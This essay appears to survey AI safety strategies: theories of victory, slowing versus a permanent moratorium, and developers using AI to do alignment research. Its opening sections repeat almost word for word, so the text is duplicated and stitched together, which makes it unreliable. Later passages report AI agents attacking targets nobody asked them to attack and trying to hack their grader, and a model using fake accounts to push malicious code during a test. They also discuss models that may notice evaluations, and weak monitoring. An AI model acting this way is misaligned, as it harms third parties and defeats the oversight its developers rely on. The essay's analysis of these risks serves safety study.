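# Theories of victory for AI safety, and where slowing AI fits

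## What a theory of victory is, and how slowing differs from a moratorium

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. People in the field have written far more about how things could go wrong than about what success would look like. A theory of victory describes a world in which the danger has passed and a believable route to it. People disagree sharply about the route. Some would rely on technical work done while companies build the systems, others on a single leading country or on defences spread among several countries, and others on an agreement to slow down or stop. Much of the argument depends on whether slowing AI is a weaker form of stopping it for good or a different policy.

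### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The main worry about it comes from how developers make AI systems. They train a system by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up pursuing something they didn't want. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a system much more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off, which is called loss of control.

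Loss of control is only part of the danger. In a post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, sorts the threats into four kinds: deliberate misuse, structural pressures such as arms races, accidents in complex systems, and "agential" threats, where a system with goals of its own seeks power over humanity. Solving alignment addresses only the agential kind. The four kinds can also worsen one another. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would increase the risk of loss of control, war between great powers, and damage to liberal democracy.

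Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Many proposals for restraint start with chips because they are physical objects that governments can track. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed limit on compute becomes less restrictive over time. Suppose a treaty caps the compute of a single training run, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. After three years, the cap would allow systems that would have needed eight times as much compute when the treaty began. The parties would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to keep the same limit on capability.

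Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make this worse. Each improved system could do the next round of research faster, so the time between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI might shrink to months.

### An end state and a way to reach it

The phrase "theory of victory" comes from warfare, where it means the conditions for winning and the broad strategy for bringing them about. Writers on AI had borrowed it before 2024, usually to mean any complete story of how things go well. That year, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock defined it more strictly in *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, a post for Convergence Analysis. Their definition requires both an endgame, meaning a secure end state, and a strategy that could plausibly get there.

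Katzke and Bullock's case for thinking this way is mostly practical. A chess beginner can memorise a dozen opening traps and how to avoid each one, or can learn one sound arrangement of pieces and aim for it every game. They think AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer AI) has mostly taken the first approach. They also worry that people who each fight one threat can undo each other's work without noticing, because they are aiming for different end states and have never said so.

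An endgame has to deliver existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is negligible and stays so. Katzke and Bullock argue that mutual nuclear deterrence does not meet this standard, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because deterrence holds only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents.

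The endgame also has to keep humanity's options open. A worldwide surveillance state run by an obedient AI might be extremely safe, but it would fail this requirement if nobody could ever change it. Katzke and Bullock would like room for a "long reflection", a period in which people work out what relationship with AI they want in the long run. In their view, the endgame must leave a good society possible, though it need not be one itself.

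A strategy must be plausible, and it must tell somebody what to do. A plan in which every major AI company voluntarily agrees at once to stop isn't very plausible. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI progress for good, which would be a fine outcome, but hoping for one doesn't tell anyone what to do. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, sets a similar standard in *What makes a good AI safety plan*, which says a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why". By that measure most existing plans are bad, usually because they are utopian or vague.

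Finally, a theory of victory should be robust, meaning that it passes all of these tests in every plausible scenario. A scenario is a combination of answers to open questions, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment turns out to be. Three possible answers to each of those two questions give nine scenarios, which a person can think through, but the number grows quickly as questions are added. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 uncertain features of the AI future with 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They reduced these to four by surveying experts and using a computer to find clusters in the answers. The four scenarios are therefore only as good as the experts' forecasts, and experts have a poor record at forecasting AI.

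Probably no single plan can be robust across every plausible scenario, and Katzke and Bullock more or less concede this. They write that a robust theory would likely be a set of conditionals, each specifying which endgame to pursue in a given kind of world and by what strategy. They discuss three candidates (a moratorium, a single AI-backed enforcer, and defensive technology that outpaces attack) and do not choose between them.

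*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses different criteria. It compares "strategic visions", high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI, with three dangers in mind: takeover by misaligned systems, war brought on by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. According to BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a course page that assigns the report, the report covers nine visions and rates each on those dangers and on feasibility. The choice of criteria matters when a plan does well on one and badly on another. Under the Katzke and Bullock tests, a war that humanity survives counts against a plan only indirectly, whereas Delaney and colleagues rate the risk of war separately.

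### Why a low, steady risk is not security

It might seem that pushing the danger down to some small level and holding it there would be enough, since this is how societies treat most hazards. The trouble is that nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the chances accumulate. If the risk is the same every year, call it *p*, then the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

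If the chance of catastrophe *p* is 1% a year and *n* is 100 years, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of catastrophe over the century is therefore about 63%, the figure Convergence Analysis gives. Over 300 years it is about 95%.

The post concludes from this that a theory of victory should keep lowering the yearly risk instead of letting it level off. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future time is a little under 10%.

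One reader of the post *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* agreed that a 1% yearly risk is unacceptable but argued that a constant risk could be fine if it were low enough. If the expected wait until catastrophe were many millions of years, other projects would do more good than reducing the risk further. This seems right. At one chance in a million per year, the risk over a century is about 0.01%, and few people would reorganise the world to reduce it. So the calculation shows only that a yearly risk that sounds small may add up to a large one, not that every constant risk is intolerable.

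The threshold Katzke and Bullock suggest, an expected time to failure of "several hundreds or thousands of years", is also open to question. At a constant risk, an expected wait of 500 years implies an 18% chance of catastrophe within the first century, and a wait of 1,000 years implies nearly 10%. Neither is negligible in any ordinary sense. Their definition can also be met if the risk stays negligible until humanity has had time to plan its future carefully, and the threshold makes more sense as a description of a long reprieve than of a final state. A policy that only gives people more time, such as slowing AI, cannot be the end state, but it can still be very valuable if they use the time to reach one. Convergence Analysis allows for pursuing something achievable in the short term in order to work out something sustainable later.

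### Whether one plan is the right thing to ask for

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI safety needs a playbook for now, and that the demand for a plan is misplaced. A playbook is a set of actions that each improve the odds. Karnofsky's covers four areas: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. A modest gain in any of them would help somewhat. For most of them, a large enough gain in that area alone could put the world in a good position even if the other three went badly. One such gain would be a cheap alignment method that kept working on systems far smarter than people. Another would be a careful company getting a lead of several months, which it could use to have its AI systems do safety research.

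How persuasive this is depends largely on how likely one thinks catastrophe is by default. If the world already has a fair chance of avoiding it, many small improvements add up, and nobody needs to know every step in advance. Karnofsky grants that people who think catastrophe is nearly certain by default will want something more like a plan, but he doesn't share their confidence.

Some actions in the playbook work against other people's plans. Helping a careful company stay at the front may be excellent if safety depends on a responsible leader. It looks much worse if safety depends on nobody building powerful AI, because one more strong competitor speeds up the race. Karnofsky calls this the trickiest entry and the one with the largest downside, and disclosed when making the argument that his wife is president of Anthropic, a company of the kind in question. Information security is a much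 easier case, since making it hard to steal a powerful AI system seems useful under nearly any end state. The playbook is therefore enough for uncontested actions, but for contested ones it needs something like the Katzke and Bullock framework, because nobody can say whether such an action helps without saying what it is supposed to lead to.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Michael Dickens, 2026) makes a different complaint, that plans tend to be too fragile. It calls the usual kind "depth-first", meaning a sequence of steps that each work only if some assumption holds. The example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which Dickens considers the best from any leading AI company. Dickens counts eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work, and says there are more. If each of the eight were 90% likely and independent of the others, all eight would hold only 43% of the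 time.

A breadth-first plan combines several simultaneous actions chosen to rest on different assumptions. If three independent approaches each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one works. The true benefit is smaller because real approaches are rarely independent, and a surprise that makes one fail, such as much faster AI progress than expected, may well make the others fail too. Dickens finds some breadth in Google's plan, which is to try both to train systems that have no harmful goals and to limit the damage if that training fails.

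Katzke and Bullock can accept much of this. Robustness is already one of their tests, and they say in a footnote that one could equally speak of a portfolio of theories of victory, and consider the distinction unimportant. They advise people who can't tell which theory is right to prefer actions that support several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. Where few such actions exist, they would commit fully to one theory or to a small compatible group.

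I think the footnote passes over a real difference, though.

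## What a theory of victory is, and how slowing differs from a moratorium

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People in the field have written far more about how things could go wrong than about what success would look like. A theory of victory describes a world in which the danger has passed and gives a believable route to it. People disagree sharply about the route. Some would rely on technical work while companies build the systems, some on a single leading country, some on defences spread among several countries, and some on an agreement to slow down or stop. Much of the argument depends on whether slowing AI is a weaker version of stopping it for good or a different kind of policy.

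### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. The main worry about it comes from how AI systems are trained. Developers adjust billions of internal numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, so the trained system may end up pursuing something other than what they wanted. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If alignment fails in a system much more capable than the people overseeing it, the result may be loss of control, meaning that they can neither correct the system nor switch it off.

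Loss of control is only part of the danger. In a post on scenario planning, Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, sorts the threats into four kinds: deliberate misuse, structural pressures such as arms races, accidents in complex systems, and "agential" threats, where a system with goals of its own seeks power over humanity. Solving alignment addresses only the agential threats. One kind of threat can also make another more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would increase the risk of loss of control, war between great powers, and damage to liberal democracy.

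Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Many proposals for restraint start with chips because they are physical objects that governments can track. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed compute limit becomes less restrictive over time. Suppose a treaty caps the compute of a single training run, and each year better methods halve the compute a given capability needs. After three years, the cap would allow systems that would have needed eight times as much compute when the treaty began. The parties would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level to keep the same limit on capability.

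Automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make this worse. Each improved system could do the next round of research faster, so the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond that level might shrink to months.

### An end state and a way to reach it

The phrase "theory of victory" comes from warfare, where it means the conditions for winning and the broad strategy for achieving them. Earlier writers on AI usually used it for any complete story of how things go well. In 2024, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock defined it more strictly in *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, a post for Convergence Analysis, as an endgame, meaning a secure end state, and a strategy that could plausibly reach it.

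Katzke and Bullock argue for this approach mostly on practical grounds. A chess beginner can memorise a dozen opening traps and how to dodge each one, or can learn one sound arrangement of pieces and aim for it every game. They think AI governance (the rules and institutions that steer AI) has too often taken the first approach, dealing with threats one at a time. They also worry that people working on separate threats can unknowingly undo each other's work, because they are aiming for different end states and have never said so.

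An endgame has to deliver existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is negligible and stays so. Katzke and Bullock argue that mutual nuclear deterrence does not meet this standard, even though no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, because it holds only as long as the nuclear powers behave roughly like rational agents.

The endgame also has to keep humanity's options open. A worldwide surveillance state run by an obedient AI might be extremely safe, but it would fail this requirement if nobody could ever change it. Katzke and Bullock would like room for a "long reflection", a period for people to work out what relationship with AI they want in the long run. They require only that the endgame leave a good society possible.

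A strategy must be plausible, and it must tell somebody what to do. A plan in which every major AI company voluntarily agrees to stop at the same time isn't very plausible. An unforeseen technical barrier might halt AI progress for good, but hoping for one doesn't tell anybody what to do. *What makes a good AI safety plan*, from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, similarly says that a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why". By that standard, most existing plans are bad, often because they are utopian or vague.

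The last criterion is robustness, which means that a theory of victory should pass all of these tests in every plausible scenario. A scenario is a particular combination of things nobody yet knows, such as how soon very powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment turns out to be. Three possible answers to each of those two questions give nine scenarios, which a person can think through, but the number grows quickly as questions are added. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis reviews, listed 14 uncertain features of the AI future with 47 possible values among them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They reduced these to four by surveying experts and using a computer to find clusters in the answers. The four scenarios are therefore only as reliable as the experts' forecasts, and experts have a poor record at forecasting AI.

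A single plan probably can't be robust across every plausible scenario, and Katzke and Bullock more or less concede this. They write that a robust theory would likely be a set of conditionals that specify which endgame to pursue, and by what strategy, in each kind of world. They discuss three candidates (a moratorium, a single AI-backed enforcer, and defensive technology that outpaces attack) and do not choose between them.

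*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, uses different criteria. It compares "strategic visions", high-level views of how to get through the transition to powerful AI, with three dangers in mind: takeover by misaligned systems, war brought on by competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. According to BlueDot Impact's *Visions of Victory*, a course page that assigns the report, it covers nine visions and rates each on those dangers and on feasibility. The choice of criteria matters when a plan does well on one and badly on another. Katzke and Bullock's tests count a war that humanity survives against a plan only indirectly, whereas Delaney and colleagues score the risk of war separately.

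### Why a low, steady risk is not security

It might seem that pushing the danger down to some small level and holding it there would be enough, since this is how societies treat most hazards. But nobody recovers from an existential catastrophe, so the chances accumulate. If the risk is the same every year, call it *p*, then the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 100, humanity gets through the century with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so the chance of catastrophe is about 63%, the figure Convergence Analysis gives. Over 300 years, the chance rises to about 95%.

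Convergence Analysis concludes that a theory of victory should keep lowering the yearly risk instead of letting it settle at a constant level. If the risk starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each year, the total risk over all future time is a little under 10%.

One reader of that post, *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, agreed that 1% a year is unacceptable but argued that a constant risk could be fine if it were low enough. If the expected wait until catastrophe were many millions of years, other projects would do more good than reducing the risk further. This seems right. At one chance in a million per year, the risk over a century is about 0.01%, and few people would reorganise the world to reduce it. The calculation therefore shows that a yearly risk which sounds small may be large over time, but not that every constant risk is intolerable.

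Katzke and Bullock suggest a threshold of "several hundreds or thousands of years" for the expected time to failure. At a constant risk, an expected wait of 500 years implies an 18% chance of catastrophe within the first century, and a wait of 1,000 years implies nearly 10%. Neither chance is negligible in the ordinary sense. Their definition can also be met if the risk stays negligible until humanity has had time to plan its future carefully, and the threshold makes more sense as a description of a long breathing space than of a final state. A policy of slowing AI that only provides time cannot be the end state, but it can still be very valuable if people use the time to reach one.

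### Whether one plan is the right thing to ask for

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks AI safety needs a playbook for now, and that the demand for a plan is misplaced. By a playbook he means a set of actions that each improve the odds. His has four entries: alignment research, standards and monitoring, AI companies that are both successful and careful, and information security. A modest gain in any of them would help somewhat, and a large enough gain in any except security could put the world in a good position even if everything else went badly. One such gain would be an alignment method that took few resources and kept working on systems far smarter than people. Another would be a careful company with a lead of several months, which it could use to have its AI systems do safety research.

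How persuasive this argument is depends a lot on how likely catastrophe is by default. If the world has a fair chance of avoiding it anyway, many small improvements add up, and nobody needs to know every step in advance. Karnofsky grants that people who think catastrophe is close to certain by default will want something more like a plan, but he is less sure of catastrophe than they are.

The playbook's weakness is that some of its actions work against other people's plans. Helping a careful company stay at the front may be excellent if safety depends on a responsible leader, but it looks much worse if the goal is for nobody to build powerful AI, because one more strong competitor speeds up the race. Karnofsky calls this the trickiest entry and the one with the largest downside, and he disclosed when making the argument that his wife is president of Anthropic, a leading AI company. Information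 security is a much easier case, because making a powerful AI system hard to steal seems useful under nearly any end state. The playbook is enough for uncontested actions like this, but contested ones need something like the framework that Katzke and Bullock offer, since nobody can say whether they help without saying what end state they should lead to.

A different complaint is that plans tend to be too fragile. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) calls the usual kind "depth-first", meaning a sequence of steps that each work only if some assumption holds. His example is Google's safety plan of April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. He counts eight conditions that must all hold for the plan to work, and says there are more. If each of the eight were 90% likely and independent of the rest, all eight would hold only 43% of the time.

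A breadth-first plan combines several actions chosen to rest on different assumptions. If three independent approaches each have a 50% chance of working, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will. The real benefit is smaller because approaches are rarely independent, and a surprise that makes one fail, such as much faster AI progress than expected, may well make the others fail too. Dickens does find some breadth in Google's plan, which aims both to train systems without harmful goals and to limit the damage if that training fails.

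Katzke and Bullock can accommodate much of this. Robustness is already one of their tests, and they note in a footnote that one could just as well speak of a portfolio of theories of victory, a distinction they consider unimportant. They advise people who can't tell which theory is right to prefer actions that support several, such as raising public awareness of AI risk and strengthening the organisations that govern AI. Where few such actions exist, they would commit fully to one theory or a small group of compatible ones.

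That footnote leaves out a difference between the two, though. People can act on a set of conditionals only once they know which kind of world they are in, and they may not find out in time. Dickens would run the approaches side by side, which doesn't require that knowledge but leaves less effort for each one, and some of the approaches may interfere with each other.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping for good

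Slowing AI seems likely to support several theories of victory at once. Whether it does depends on what people mean by the term, which they use for quite different things.

Slowing is any measure that makes dangerous AI capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. A safety rule that makes a company spend six extra months on tests before training a larger model counts as slowing, even if legislators wrote the rule only to improve cybersecurity.

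A pause stops some kind of AI development, with the expectation that it will resume. For example, all the leading companies might halt their largest training runs for six months. Pauses vary in timing and purpose. *Pause For Thought*, the blog Astral Codex Ten's guide to the debate, describes a "surgical" pause that comes just before dangerous AI arrives, when safety researchers have the most advanced systems to experiment on, and a "regulatory" pause that adds a political plan for using the time.

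A permanent moratorium is a ban on AI beyond some threshold, intended to last indefinitely as the end state itself. Katzke and Bullock quote a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI. He proposes a worldwide ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train a system, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. The ceiling would fall as algorithms improve. The moratorium is "permanent" in the sense that it has no scheduled end. Humanity could still lift the ban if it found robust safeguards, so Katzke and Bullock think a moratorium would keep options open.

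These ideas are easy to confuse. The EA Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, has an *AI moratorium* page that indexes posts about "a temporary or permanent pause on AI capabilities research". The page includes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

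Gideon Futerman, who wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Katzke, argued on the EA Forum in August 2024 for distinguishing slowing AI from a permanent moratorium. In Futerman's view, slowing is useful across a wide range of theories of victory, because many of them need time for alignment research or for new institutions. A permanent moratorium is one particular theory of victory, and in the long run it requires actions that the others do not, above all an international body strong enough to keep enforcing it. Futerman would drop the word "pause" altogether because it leads some people to overestimate the difficulty of slowing, which they assume needs a strict global agreement, and others to underestimate the difficulty of a moratorium, which they assume will follow from enough slowing.

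Neither claim is true by definition. A moratorium also delays dangerous AI for as long as it holds, but the delay serves a different purpose. The claim about slowing could fail for particular plans. For example, a rule that binds only the most careful developer would hurt a strategy that depends on that developer staying ahead. The claim about a moratorium is qualified with "in the long run" because a cap on training compute could be the first step in either policy. A cap meant to give alignment research more time can lapse once the research is done, but a cap meant as a moratorium has to keep working against chips and methods that nobody has invented yet.

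## Making AI safe through technical work as it is built

OpenAI and Anthropic both follow some version of a plan in which careful developers solve alignment while they build ever stronger AI, using each generation of systems to help make the next one safe. The plan needs neither a permanent cap on compute nor an international body to enforce one. Its most prominent defender is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In September 2026 he added that developers would have to slow down for it to work.

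### The steps

Developers start by trying to make today's models safe enough to trust with research, a lower standard than perfect alignment. These models must do their assigned work honestly, report their mistakes and accept correction. *The Checklist*, an outline of the strategy from inside Anthropic, sets the goal of largely solving alignment fine-tuning (the late stage of training that shapes how a model behaves) by the time models can automate large parts of research. It calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" at this stage, within the limits of the company's safety policy, because safety researchers need access to the most capable systems.

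Developers then have these models do most of the safety research. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers this important because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". A company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026), its September account of how its staff use AI, that one reason to build an automated AI researcher is that it could also work on alignment.

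Before building each new generation of AI, developers test the current one in situations designed to tempt it into misbehaving, monitor what it does inside the company, and try to read its internal workings. If it passes, they give it a larger share of the work, and eventually AI systems choose research directions and review one another's results with little human help. The process ends with superintelligent systems that pursue the goals people intended and help defend against AI that others built carelessly.

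Carlsmith names three factors that determine whether this goes well. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous a given system is, or the next one would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when going ahead would be too dangerous. Most of the strategy's effort goes into safety progress, but it also needs restraint, because risk evaluation is of little use to a developer who will go ahead whatever the result. Carlsmith also points out that safety progress takes time even if AI systems do all the work.

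A made-up example shows how much the checks matter. Suppose each new generation of AI has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the checks miss a quarter of the dangerous ones. The chance that a dangerous system slips through is then 5% per generation, and the chance that at least one does so over six generations is about 26%. Halving the miss rate lowers that to about 14%. These figures understate the risk because they treat the generations as independent, when a misaligned model that slips through will help to build and check its successor.

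### Amodei's version

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how carefully developers train their systems, how well they can see inside them, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero.

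One careful company can't achieve this alone, because a careless rival could still cause a catastrophe. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its reputation for responsible practices attracts staff, which pushes competitors to match those practices. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few of these conversations the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. He concedes that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the whole field.

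The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that good practice can make the risk acceptable but never really argues for it. By staying in front, Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, which is a bad trade if even the best company's safety work is inadequate. The recruiting story makes it plausible that competitors will copy a practice that job candidates like and that requires little sacrifice, but this doesn't answer the objection. It is less clear that they would copy a practice that takes months off a company's lead, and Amodei's evidence there is mainly that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its own lead.

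Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons why he now wants a slower pace. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

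The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they led to a Senate hearing where Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, testified (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that alignment doesn't improve in the meantime. The incident is better evidence about the first step of the strategy, because it shows that a frontier developer had not yet made its agents safe enough to leave alone with a task.

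The September essay proposes that companies give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluator access without waiting for its rivals. In November it added a 14-day wait before using new frontier models to improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

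Amodei thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of the models available then to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study them to learn how such behaviour arises. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce" the risk.

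He still considers a stop infeasible and undesirable. Authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the world would lose large benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop development if it no longer believed that. His case against stopping therefore depends heavily on how well the technical work is going.

### How much of the research AI already does

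OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gave estimates of how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main ones:

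| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI therefore carries out a growing share of the work but makes a much smaller share of the decisions. Even on the shorter tasks, it needs help or fails more than half the time.

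The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

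The estimate is fairly fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but alignment research often has none.

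These findings support the claim that AI can do a lot of research, but they don't settle whether safety benefits as much as capability does. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Even an equal speed-up would cause trouble, because people would be no faster at understanding the results and deciding what to do about them, while a more capable model would arrive sooner each time.

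### Whether anyone can tell that a model is safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concludes that this is probably right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

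The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Their reasoning still poses a problem for the strategy. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe for now whatever its goals are, but that reassurance disappears as models improve. The strategy needs models good enough to do most of the safety research, and the argument from limited capability is weakest for those models.

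METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion that its February models carried a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it was less sure and considered a factor above two plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

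Another problem with tests of behaviour is that a model may recognise a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise in which it deliberately gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The models may have learned to behave better, or they may have become better at noticing when someone is evaluating them. If developers can't distinguish these explanations, a good test result is much weaker evidence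 of how a model will act once it has more power.

Reading a model's internal workings could help make it safe, since its internal activity might be harder to disguise than its behaviour. In 2025 Amodei hoped for something like a highly accurate brain scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". He also warned that AI was ahead of this research and advancing very quickly, so developers may need the scan before anyone can build it.

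Outside evaluators are supposed to make up for a company's bias in judging its own work. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei conceding the need for them: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works because the law requires it. Karpf expects evaluators without that legal backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron, or to leave for much better paid jobs at the company they are evaluating.

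METR's experience partly supports Karpf's objection. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job there and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment from Anthropic. But Anthropic could redact whatever it liked, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers speed up. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic did let METR publish conclusions unflattering to the company. The objection is a reason to put evaluators' powers into law, which Amodei also proposed in November, rather than to do without evaluators.

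### Whether AI can do the work that would show it is trustworthy

The plan looks circular. Developers want AI to do the research that would tell them whether they can trust AI.

Researchers can check some of an AI model's work without trusting the model. If it reports a security flaw, engineers can confirm that the flaw exists. If it proposes a new training method, researchers can try it on a small model. They can also plant errors in a piece of work to see whether an AI reviewer finds them, or use an older model, which they understand better, to monitor a newer one.

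Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how far this goes. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during three cybersecurity tests. It had found these cases by using AI agents to search roughly 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet. The search missed a set of records, including one from a fourth break-in, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company discovered the gap only while gathering material to share with METR. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

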